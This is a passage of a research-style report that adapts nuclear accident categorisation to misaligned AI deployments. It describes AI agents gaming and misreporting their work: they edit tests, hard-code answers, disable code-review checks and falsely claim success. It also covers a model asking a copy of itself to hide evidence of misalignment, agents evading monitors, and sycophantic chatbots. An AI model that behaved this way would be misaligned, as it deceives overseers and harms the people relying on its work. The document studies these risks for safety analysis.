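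The answer can also change after deployment. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, let it work without approving each step in about 20 percent of sessions, while experienced users do so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users, so they may be supervising it differently rather than less. A reactor accident's damage state describes one moment, but a deployment can last for years, so an analyst would need to review its category from time to time.

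### What the list leaves out

Capability is the most obvious omission, since Huang and colleagues treat it as one of their three factors. A power-seeking model that can barely use a computer is less dangerous than one that can break into other machines. Analysts could account for this by assessing each generation of models separately, much as nuclear analysts assess each plant.

Self-preservation fits under power-seeking, which includes resisting correction, but the four types have no clear place for curiosity or pro-AI bias. A fifth type, "other", would cover both, although the deployments in it might have little in common.

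Another important factor is whether the agent can complete its task within its limits. According to Bouke, one developer's figures imply that agents coordinated with each other outside their limits about 47 times as often on tasks they never solved as on tasks they solved. An analyst usually can't know in advance which tasks users will assign, so this factor fails the timing test. It would fit better in the later analysis of what happens after deployment.

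Even the six attributes may be hard to fill in, because no single organisation has all the facts. The developer can test for the type of misalignment, while the customer knows what the model can access and who checks its work. Anthropic says it has limited visibility into the systems its customers build. For example, it can't reliably tell which requests belong to the same session or see whether a person later reviews the result.

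Published tests have similar gaps. Bouke examined 102 safety evaluations of agents and found that 87 recorded whether an agent broke its limits or violated the task's specification. Only 26 treated stopping safely as a separate outcome, and 20 did both. None reported everything needed to estimate the full chance of an escape.

### From 288 combinations to nine categories

The attributes' values can be combined in 4 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 288 ways. Estimating the harm from each combination would be hopeless, but many of the distinctions make little difference to the harm once others are known. The French team at IRSN used the same principle to reduce eight combinations for an injection system to five.

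The table shows one way to merge them. It first divides deployments by whether monitoring works, just as reactor analysts first divide accidents by whether containment is intact.

| Monitoring | Damage category | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Any type, with chat or tools | 96 |
| Works | Any type, with privileged systems | 48 |
| Does not work | Sycophantic, small or medium scale | 24 |
| Does not work | Sycophantic, large scale | 12 |
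| Does not work | Reward-hacking, with chat or tools | 24 |
| Does not work | Reward-hacking, with privileged systems | 12 |
| Does not work | Sabotage-prone or power-seeking, chat only | 24 |
| Does not work | Sabotage-prone or power-seeking, with tools or privileged systems; does not conceal its conduct and can be withdrawn | 12 |
| Does not work | Sabotage-prone or power-seeking, with tools or privileged systems; conceals its conduct or cannot be withdrawn | 36 |
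| Total | | 288 |

The total confirms that each combination has exactly one place. It doesn't measure how common each category is, since one combination could describe thousands of deployments and another none. It also depends on every model having a single type, although models can show several at once.

If monitoring works, little harm gets through, so the type of misalignment matters less. The AI's access still matters because a single missed action on a privileged system could do serious harm. If monitoring doesn't work, the number of users is likely to matter most for sycophancy, which harms people through conversation. For reward hacking, access is a rough guide to how much depends on the faulty work.

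A damage category would have to record whether a sabotage-prone or power-seeking model has tools, because a model that can only chat needs a person to act for it. If the model has tools, the category would also have to record whether people could regain control, much as the letter R in the Surry label marks systems that could work again if the power returned. Developers might still discover what an unmonitored model is doing by reading its records and then switch it off, but only if the records are accurate and the model is on servers they control.

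The table otherwise leaves out concealment, because concealment mainly defeats monitoring, and once monitoring has failed, the reason often matters as little as why a diesel generator didn't start.

Each merger is a judgement unsupported by simulations. The riskiest is probably the one that ignores scale for reward hacking, because it puts a coding assistant with millions of users in the same category as one with ten. Splitting that category by scale would be easy. For the other merged categories, analysts could follow the IAEA's advice and let a suitably severe case represent the whole group, though this would overstate the harm from the milder cases.

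### Where the containment comparison breaks down

Working monitoring is the closest AI equivalent of a reactor's containment building because it stands between a misaligned model and the harm it could do. The model's access and the scale of its deployment are more like the amount of radioactive material in the core, since they limit how much harm the model could do. Withdrawing the model resembles closing a leak after it has started.

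The comparison also helps to plan the analysis. If monitoring works, an analyst has to ask what it might miss, but if it has failed, the analyst can go almost directly to assessing the harm that access and scale allow, as with a containment bypass.

Limits on tools and permissions don't block sycophancy, because it does harm through the model's replies, which the product is designed to deliver. Monitoring would have to recognise flattery in those replies.

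A deeper problem is that an AI agent, unlike a reactor, may have some control over how it fails. It may be able to look for the weakest safeguard and wait to act until no one is monitoring it.

The failure rate of a company's safeguards depends on the model, so it can't be measured once and applied to every model. Suppose the safeguards block 99 of the 100 ways an agent could exceed its permissions. An agent that tried one at random would succeed 1 percent of the time, but an agent that recognised the unblocked way would get past the same safeguards almost every time.

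Bouke gives the same warning about the formula for escapes. The multiplication is correct, but it doesn't separate the agent's contribution from that of its surroundings. What an agent tries depends on its opportunities and on which earlier attempts failed, and its chance of success depends on what it tries.

An agent can also keep trying, so a safeguard that looks adequate for one attempt may be poor protection against an agent that runs all day. In one of Bouke's examples, each attempt has a 1 percent chance of ending in an escape and an equal chance of finishing the task properly. After up to ten attempts, the chance of an escape is 9.2 percent. If both chances are 10 percent per attempt, the chance of an escape rises to 44.6 percent.

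The monitoring record may itself be misleading. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies a safety-engineering method that examines how control over a system can fail. Its cases include an AI system that appears compliant but acts independently, one that follows its operators' commands only because they match its own decisions, and one that avoids some controls but not others. In each case, operators could believe that their controls worked, so the most dangerous deployments could end up in the mildest categories.

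The reactor comparison fits better when nothing is working against the safeguards. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates accidental from adversarial loss of control. Accidental cases, such as several AI systems driving each other into a spiral, should stop when someone disconnects the systems. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends automatic circuit breakers and compares them to a scram, the emergency shutdown of a reactor. An adversarial system could adapt to the response, for instance by leaving dormant copies of itself on other machines.

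Gruetzemacher considers only catastrophes, but the distinction is useful for smaller cases too. A sycophantic model usually has no reason to defeat a monitor, and neither does a reward-hacking model unless the monitor affects its score. A model that conceals sabotage does have a reason to, which makes it harder to be sure even that anyone can withdraw it.

Results from one study suggest that better monitoring helps only a little. Huang and colleagues told a monitor which evasive tactics to expect from one model, and the rate of undetected harmful conduct fell from 32 to 30 percent. In scenarios where the model competed with other agents, the rate fell from 48 to 37 percent. The monitor reviewed each case only after it was over, so even perfect detection wouldn't have prevented the harm.

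An analyst should therefore be slow to mark monitoring as working when a model conceals its conduct. A reasonable standard would be a test in which that model, or one at least as capable, tries to get past the monitor and fails. Without such a test, it is safer to assume that monitoring does not work, in keeping with the IAEA's warning against assumptions that understate a release.

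## What harm follows when a reward-hacking model is deployed?

The illustrative scheme divides reward-hacking models that nobody monitors effectively into those with and without access to privileged systems. Most evidence on how such models behave comes from programming, because automated tests give a model a definite score to maximize.

A model can keep cheating after deployment, even though it no longer gets a reward for a high score. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, offers an explanation in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). Cheating can raise a model's score during training, training reinforces whatever raises the score, and the behaviour carries over to similar tasks.

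### One altered test

Suppose a company sells concert tickets online. Students should get 10 percent off, but the website charges them the full price, and a developer asks a coding agent to fix the error. An automated test checks that a $100 ticket costs a student $90.

The agent tries a few repairs, but none works. It then changes the test so that $100 counts as the right answer, and reports that the discount works. The developer sees that every test has passed and puts the new version online. Students keep paying full price until one complains.

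If 200 students buy a ticket each day and the complaint takes two weeks to arrive, the company owes 2,800 refunds of $10, or $28,000. That sum leaves out students who saw the full price and didn't buy.

Editing the test is the crudest of four methods of cheating that Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, identified. The other three leave the test alone. In the ticket example, they would work like this:

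- The program recognises the exact ticket in the test and charges $90 for it, but charges full price for every other ticket.
- The program counts how often it has run and gives a different answer when the test runs.
- The program returns a specially built object in place of a price, and the object counts as equal to any number.

A reviewer might spot an edited test in the list of changed files but would have to read the new code closely to spot the other cheating methods. In one set of tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79 percent of their cheats, while OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods more than 14 percent of the time. Making the tests read-only would stop most of the Claude models' cheating but less of GPT-5's and o3's.

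### How often models cheat

In its 2025 report, which concentrated on o3, METR caught the model cheating in 0.7 percent of runs on HCAST, a collection of software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of about 30 percent. On one of those tasks, o3 cheated in every run. METR suggests that o3 may have cheated more on RE-Bench because it could read the whole scoring program, or because the tasks were harder.

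On many tasks, o3 could recognise that it was cheating. After it produced one plan to cheat, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces METR's figures for one task, on which changing the instructions made little difference to how often o3 planned to cheat. It planned to cheat in 80 percent of runs with the original instructions, 80 percent when METR told it not to cheat, and 95 percent when METR asked it to use only methods the task's designer probably intended. METR ran each version only 20 times, so the differences could be due to chance.

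Zhong and colleagues found a way to count cheating without judging each case. They took tasks from two existing coding benchmarks and altered the tests to contradict the written instructions. One altered test, for example, required the answer 3 when the correct answer was 2. A program that follows the instructions can't pass such a test, so every pass counts as cheating. The researchers told the models to follow the written instructions, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong.

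When one test had a wrong answer, GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of the tasks based on SWE-bench, which involve repairing large programs. It cheated on only 2.9 percent of the short programming problems from LiveCodeBench.

The rates also depended heavily on the instructions and on whether the model could opt out of the task. The table shows results for tasks in which two tests contradicted each other.

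| Tasks | Change | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short problems | Stricter instructions | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Short problems | Stricter instructions | o3 | Over 85% | 33% |
| Large programs | Stricter instructions | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Large programs | Stricter instructions | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Large programs | Option to stop and call a person | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
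| Large programs | Option to stop and call a person | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The option to call a person helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. It still looks like a practical safeguard for some models, since Zhong and colleagues found that it reduced performance on ordinary tasks relatively little.

These rates don't apply directly to a company's daily work, because they measure how often a model cheats on tasks it can't complete honestly. If 2 percent of a company's tasks were impossible as written and the model cheated on half of those, it would cheat on 1 percent of all tasks, plus any cheating on tasks that could be done honestly.

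### Newer models

The 2026 results don't show a steady trend. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer.

METR was trying to measure Sol's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which a model succeeds half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheats counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considers neither figure reliable. When it discarded the cheating attempts instead, it had no data left for several of the long tasks, so cheating seems to have been especially common on some of the hardest work.

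After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model goes beyond its authorised target. In September, OpenAI reported that Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its production safeguards, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. The test measures overreach, which is related to faking a test result but distinct from it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

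Anthropic's models have also come to cheat less on impossible coding problems. According to *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of the company's findings, Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45 percent of them and the later Claude Mythos Preview on 37.5 percent. When instructed not to cheat, Opus 4.6 still did so on 37.5 percent and Mythos Preview on 20 percent.

Anthropic's September 2026 system card covering Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a much lower figure, with incidents, some involving disabled checks, in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions. The model's actions in these incidents were aimed at finishing the user's task. However, a completion is a single response, one coding job can take many responses, and most responses give a model no reason to cheat.

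Rogero finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often. An analyst would therefore have to measure how often each model cheats, using tasks like those it will do once deployed.

### Cheating in real work

The best evidence from ordinary use comes from *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a 2026 study by the research group Transluce. It used AI judges to examine about 8,600 coding sessions, some from Transluce's own work and the rest from *SWE-chat*, a public collection of sessions by open-source developers.

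The judges looked for two kinds of conduct. "Overselling" means giving the user a better picture of the work than the evidence supports. "Monitor evasion" means weakening a check on the agent's own work without permission.

| Sessions | Overselling | Severe overselling | Monitor evasion | Severe monitor evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 34.7% | 1.8% | 14.7% | 1.9% |
| Transluce's own | 5.7% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

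About one in 50 SWE-chat sessions contained severe monitor evasion, where a case counted as severe if the consequences were serious or the conduct was blatant. A single user accounted for almost half of those cases. Transluce thinks this may be because that user's projects had explicit rules for reviewing code, which gave the agents more rules to break.

Both measures also count behavior that isn't reward hacking. An agent that skips a check and openly tells the user still counts as evading a monitor, and overselling can result from carelessness. The measures are useful here because they cover two steps in the ticket example, the weakened test and the false report.

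### From false success to loss

A false report of success first harms the person who asked for the work. The developer in the ticket example might close the job, start something that depends on it or tell a manager that the discount is ready. Some models seem much more prone to such reports than others. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's system card, puts the rate of dishonest code summaries at 4.6 percent for Claude Fable 5 and 65.2 percent for the older Sonnet 4.6.

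People can often tell quickly that a model has cheated. In 2025, METR considered the cheating it had seen fairly benign because the programs usually failed in obvious ways, which people could often spot by glancing at the code or trying to run it.

The damage at this stage is mostly lost time, and doing the work again repairs it. METR (2025) estimated in an August research update that agent-written code that had passed all its tests would still need an average of 26 minutes of fixing before a project could accept it. This is only a rough guide to how long repairing a cheat might take, because the estimate was subjective and the code had ordinary shortcomings. A cheat might take longer because it leaves the original problem unsolved.

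If nobody catches the false report, the defective software harms people who had no part in deciding to use AI, such as the students buying tickets. They notice only when the fault affects them. An incorrect price might bring a complaint within days, but a fault in a backup system could go unnoticed until someone needs the backup.

Developers can usually restore an earlier version of a program, but they can't always reverse what the faulty version did. The ticket company can refund its customers, but it couldn't take back leaked personal data and might not be able to recover records the program had deleted.

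Corrupted research results harm whoever builds on them, since people can lose months of work that withdrawing the result won't recover. R&D World reports that OpenAI has acknowledged "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" with GPT-5.6. How soon anyone notices a false result depends on how surprising it is. When METR asked o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip, the model's code found the answer that the scoring program had already computed and disabled part of the timing. The code appeared to run almost infinitely fast, which nobody would believe. A false improvement of 5 percent might go unnoticed until another team tried to repeat the work.

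AI research is exposed to the same problem. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, 2026) describes an audit of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a benchmark of old software bugs. In 63 percent of its successes, the model had looked up the published fix instead of working it out. After Jain's team at Cursor, a maker of programming software, removed the project history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent.

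When a model copies an existing repair instead of writing its own, the repair still works, so a customer who received it would lose nothing. The harm falls on people who trust the model's score, such as a company that uses it to choose a model for unsolved problems, which have no repair to copy.

### The numbers an estimate needs

A simple estimate multiplies four quantities:

expected daily loss = tasks per day × hacking rate × share missed in review × cost per missed fault

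If a company gives its agents 1,000 tasks a day and they cheat on 1 percent, they cheat on 10 tasks a day. If reviewers miss 40 percent of these, 4 get through. At an invented average cost of $5,000 each, the expected loss is $20,000 a day.

| Quantity | Available data |
|---|---|
| Tasks per day | A company can count them in its own records |
| Hacking rate | Many measurements, but they vary enormously with the task and the instructions |
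| Share caught in review | Zhong and colleagues measured it for AI monitors, but not for human reviewers |
| Cost per missed fault | None of the studies above measured it |

The total harm a reward-hacking model does depends partly on how many tasks it performs. A coding assistant with millions of users may do about as much harm per task as one with ten users, but far more in total. The two can share a damage category if harm is estimated per task rather than per deployment.

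Where models hack more often, review also tends to miss a larger share of the hacks. In the *ImpossibleBench* study, AI monitors caught 86 to 89 percent of cheating attempts on short problems but only 42 to 65 percent on large programs, where GPT-5 also cheated far more. Combining a hacking rate from difficult work with a detection rate from easy work would therefore underestimate the loss.

Detection rates are hard to measure. METR compared two methods of finding cheats in the same set of runs by an older Claude model. An AI monitor found four, and a search for suspiciously high scores found three. Only two cases appeared on both lists, so each method missed at least one cheat.

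The largest gap in the evidence is how much the damage costs. Transluce's judges saw only the transcripts and often couldn't tell how much a skipped test mattered. Averages from a small sample would also be misleading. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 missed faults cost $100 and the other costs $10 million. The average is about $10,100, but a company that examined 100 faults would have about a 90 percent chance of seeing only $100 faults.

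Human programmers also make mistakes, and software can be faulty even when nobody has gamed its tests, so an estimate of the harm from reward hacking should count only the losses beyond what the company would have suffered anyway.

### What makes a case more severe

An agent with access to privileged systems can bypass the reviewer who would have caught a fault. In one session that Transluce examined, a project required a reviewer to approve new code before it could be merged into the main version. The agent turned off the requirement, merged its own code and turned the requirement back on. The project's software then automatically deployed the unreviewed code to a test system. The agent had told the user only that the checks had passed and that it was merging the code.

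Transluce generally treats a bypass as less serious if a person still has to accept the code. That distinction supports giving privileged systems their own damage category. The ticket agent needed a developer to put its work online, but an agent with full control of the website could have done so itself.

Reward hacking could also do unusual damage in safety research. Suppose a developer asks an agent to test whether a new model deceives its users, and the agent alters the test so that the new model passes. The developer might then release a deceptive model, believing it was honest. That model could do far more harm than the cheating agent could have done directly.

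METR also worries that reward hacking could slow safety research more than other AI research. Researchers can measure a program's speed or a model's prediction error fairly reliably, but they have no equally good measure of alignment. When METR told o3 that the results would help scientists, o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs, although METR concedes that the model could probably tell the situation was contrived. Rogero also cites an Anthropic experiment in which learning to reward hack made a model more likely to sabotage safety research.

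The hardest cases involve work that people can no longer check. METR's reviewers could easily recognise some cheats because the model described its plan, but others required close reading by someone who knew the task. As models take on harder work, fewer people will be able to check it that closely, and reviewers could miss a larger share of faults even if the hacking rate stays the same.

Training a model against cheating can make the harm worse. If developers penalise the model whenever a monitor catches it, they also reward cheating that the monitor misses. METR suggests using the monitor to find weaknesses in the scoring program and fixing those instead of penalising the model.

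A falling rate of detected cheating could therefore mean that models cheat less or that they hide it better. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. But in some of the incidents OpenAI shared with METR, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR says it could become more concerned if later models showed much less misconduct, because they might have learned to hide it. To find out whether they had, evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems, which an ordinary pre-release test does not provide.

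## What harm follows when a sycophantic model is deployed?

A sycophantic model causes harm through the user, who acts on a doubtful plan because the model called it sound, or goes on believing something false. This can happen while the developer has full control of the model.

Most sycophantic replies probably do little harm, since people often ask about small matters and don't always take the advice. But the largest chatbots have so many users that even a very rare harm can happen every week.

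### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users far more than the company had intended. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI's first account of what happened.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the cause to training. OpenAI uses several reward signals to score a model's answers during training, and the update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

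The new version validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts an exchange, first reported by Bloomberg, in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, and it wrote them.

The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests before its release, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. Users in a small trial also seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

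The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, and OpenAI could end it that quickly because the model ran on its own servers.

OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to hold back a model that behaves badly, even if users like it. OpenAI did not estimate in either of its accounts how many people the update harmed.

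### What flattery does to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read an AI reply that either took their side or criticised them. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

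The table shows how much the sycophantic replies changed people's ratings on seven-point scales, compared with the critical replies. "Willingness to make amends" covers apologising, trying to improve the situation and changing one's behaviour.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
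| Imagined dispute, with the reply attributed to a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Neither a friendlier tone nor the belief that a person had written the reply significantly changed these two ratings. Participants in the imagined disputes also wrote a message to the other person. About 75 percent of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read a flattering one.

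These are large effects for a single exchange, but the comparison with a critical chatbot probably inflates them. According to the 2025 preprint of the study by Cheng and colleagues, that chatbot had instructions in the live experiment to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the gap may therefore come from criticism making people doubt themselves. The live experiment also measured what people intended to do just after the chat, which may differ from what they later did.

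A neutral chatbot is a better comparison, and the effects of sycophancy measured against it are much smaller. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal matters over three weeks. The sycophantic group rated its satisfaction with real-life social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group.

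The difference is 0.2 standard deviations, so if the ratings follow a bell curve, an average member of the sycophantic group was about as satisfied as someone at the 42nd percentile of the neutral group. The sycophantic group also came closer to preferring the chatbot's advice to that of friends and family, an effect of about the same size. But its members spent no less time with other people, and the researchers found no significant difference in well-being or intellectual humility.

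In an experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that people didn't blame the other party in a conflict more after one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot than after a neutral conversation. This suggests that Cheng and colleagues' results depend partly on the critical chatbot, although the two teams asked different questions.

The three-week study could overstate or understate the harm in ordinary use. The researchers chose topics on which users might be about to do something unwise, so flattery had more chance than usual to do harm. But three weeks is short, and the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations.

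*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows mathematically that sycophancy can also mislead someone who reasons perfectly well. Suppose a user has a hunch and asks a chatbot for evidence. If the chatbot picks examples because they fit the hunch, the user will see supporting examples whether the hunch is right or wrong, so the examples give no information about whether it is right. A user who takes them for a fair sample becomes more confident in the hunch with each one.

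In the mathematical model, the expected share of users who hold each belief never changes. If 60 of 100 users start with a particular wrong idea and 10 with the right one, the expected numbers are still 60 and 10 after any number of rounds. But a user who keeps testing the same idea becomes more confident in it.

Batista and Griffiths tested the effect of agreeable chatbots on 557 people, who had to work out the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers were even. Someone who guessed "each number rises by two" might get 8, 10, 12 from an agreeable chatbot, which fits both the guess and the true rule. Among people who saw even numbers chosen without regard to their guess, 29.5 percent found the rule. With an unmodified GPT-5.1, only 5.9 percent did, close to the 8.4 percent with a chatbot told to confirm their guesses. Nothing was at stake in the puzzle, so the experiment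 shows how the error arises but not how much harm it does.

### Why users rarely catch it

Flattery often leaves people pleased, so they may not notice a problem the way users of a faulty ticket website eventually notice a wrong price. In the live experiment by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated the sycophantic chatbot's answers 9 percent higher in quality and were 13 percent more willing to use it again. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, 54.6 percent chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because it seemed to understand them and was easy to talk to.

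Harmful conversations can get good ratings. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"*, a news report on Anthropic's analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, describes rare cases in which the AI undermined people's ability to make their own decisions. These users initially rated the conversations positively. A company that monitors its chatbot through user ratings could therefore mistake the harm for success, as OpenAI did in its trial.

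Warning people doesn't seem to help much either. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,800 people recruited to talk to a sycophantic chatbot about a dispute. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot was sycophantic, and others saw one that also described the harm this could do. The warnings changed what people thought of the chatbot but not its influence on them. Under the illustrative scheme, such a label would not count as working monitoring.

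### How common sycophancy is

Cheng and colleagues measured sycophancy in 11 models between March and August 2025. On general requests for advice, people endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 39 percent of the time, and the models did so 48 percentage points more often on average. The researchers also tested the models on Reddit posts in which the community had judged that the poster behaved badly. The models sided with the poster in 51 percent of those cases.

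The Decoder describes an example from the study in which someone had left rubbish hanging from a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up. This version of GPT-4o predated the April update, so withdrawing the update removed an extreme form of sycophancy but left a milder one in place.

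More recent figures come from Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), which sampled a million real conversations from March and April 2026. About 6 percent of users were asking what to do in their personal lives, and Claude was sycophantic in 9 percent of those conversations. The rate was 25 percent in conversations about relationships and 38 percent in those about spirituality. It rose from 9 to 18 percent when the user argued with Claude's first answer.

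If another chatbot had the same rates and a billion conversations a week, about 5.4 million of them would contain sycophantic personal guidance. This figure measures exposure, but Anthropic's transcripts don't show whether anyone changed their mind. The transcripts were also graded by another Claude model. The rates can't be compared with those of Cheng and colleagues to show progress, because the two studies used different questions and definitions.

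Newer models seem to flatter less. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 the first part of conversations in which older models had been sycophantic, and on relationship questions it was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, though its replies were slightly more often too discouraging or moralising. Overcorrection also does harm when a chatbot talks someone out of a good plan.

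### The lawsuits

The most serious harms attributed to chatbots are now before the courts. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in state court. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt others or kill themselves (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Arizona alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing personal information with their parents, friends or the authorities.

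Sycophancy is central to the claims of eight U.S. states suing OpenAI. They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). The states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and impose penalties and damages.

OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, but conceded that no system can be perfect. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that the company had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August. OpenAI also told reporters that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. That average could include a small number of teenagers who spend many hours on it, and they may be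 the ones at greatest risk.

The states have not yet proved these allegations. Even if they win, analysts might not learn how many people ChatGPT injured. The suits are based on consumer protection law, so a court could find that OpenAI misled people about the chatbot's safety without determining the number of injuries.

An analyst would also have to separate the alleged harms by cause. Dangerous medical advice may be an ordinary factual error, and helping someone plan an attack is misuse. If the states are right that OpenAI wanted an agreeable chatbot, the model behaved as its developer intended and would count as misaligned only because its users hadn't asked for flattery.

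Cause is also hard to establish in individual cases. When a person in crisis has spent weeks talking to a chatbot, the conversations may have made the crisis worse, or the person may have turned to the chatbot because of it. Ibrahim and colleagues cite surveys that link frequent personal conversations with AI to anxiety and depression, and note that it is similarly unclear which comes first.

### One in ten million

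Suppose that sycophancy causes one serious harm a week, such as a suicide attempt that would not otherwise have happened, for every ten million people who use a chatbot. This rate is invented, but it shows why scale matters:

1 billion weekly users ÷ 10 million = 100 serious harms a week

That would be 5,200 a year. A chatbot with the same flaw and only 10,000 users would cause one about every 19 years.

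Tests before release would almost certainly miss a harm this rare. A week-long trial with 100,000 users would have about a 1 percent chance of including even one case, and the experiments described above were far smaller.

The harm would be hard to detect even after release. Suppose 2,000 of the billion users would suffer the same kind of harm in a typical week anyway. Chance would move that number by about 45, so an extra 100 cases would barely stand out in any one week. Over a year the increase would be statistically unmistakable, but analysts would still have to rule out every other explanation for a 5 percent rise.

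OpenAI has published estimates of the share of its users who show signs of distress. These estimates measure how many distressed people are exposed to ChatGPT, not how many it has harmed. Many of these people were in distress before they opened ChatGPT, and some may have felt better afterwards. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of how users described their experiences, found that some people valued ChatGPT as an accessible substitute for therapy, while others worried that constant validation could isolate people.

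Getting from distress to harm takes two more numbers:

serious harms = people in distress × share who get a sycophantic reply × added chance of serious harm from that reply

If a million people a week were in distress, 10 percent of them got a sycophantic reply, and each such reply raised the chance of serious harm by 0.1 percentage points, the result would again be 100 people seriously harmed a week. All three figures are invented. Counting everyone in distress as harmed would overstate the harm by a factor of 10,000.

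The last factor is the hardest to measure, because researchers could not ethically give flattering replies to people in crisis to see what happened. They could instead look for changes after a sudden update such as the one in April 2025, but that update lasted only five days. At the invented rate, it would have caused about 36 extra cases among 500 million users, too few to distinguish reliably from chance.

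### Harm without an accident

The arithmetic above works only if harm comes in separate, countable events. Much of the harm from sycophancy may be slower. For example, a person might gradually stop asking friends for an honest opinion, and there would be no single event to count.

Nuclear analysts can estimate one kind of slow harm, the cancers that appear years after a release, without knowing which particular cancers the accident caused. They estimate the radiation dose people receive and the risk each dose adds. An AI analyst could treat conversations with a sycophantic model as the dose. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly warn that small effects on individuals could add up across hundreds of millions of users.

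Nobody knows how harm varies with exposure to a sycophantic model. The effects that Ibrahim and colleagues found after three weeks might grow over several years or level off. It also isn't obvious how to add the effects up. If 100 million people each lost 0.19 points of social satisfaction, the total would be 19 million points, which no one can compare with a death or a sum of money. An average loss of 0.19 points could also mean that one person in ten lost 1.9 points and the rest lost nothing. Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that the effects were concentrated among people with weaker social ties or more agreeable personalities, but other groups could still be more vulnerable.

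This kind of harm is also best measured by the amount done per month of use, rather than by frequency, because a sycophantic chatbot flatters people whenever it is running. A factory that pollutes a river every day is a closer comparison than a reactor that occasionally has an accident.

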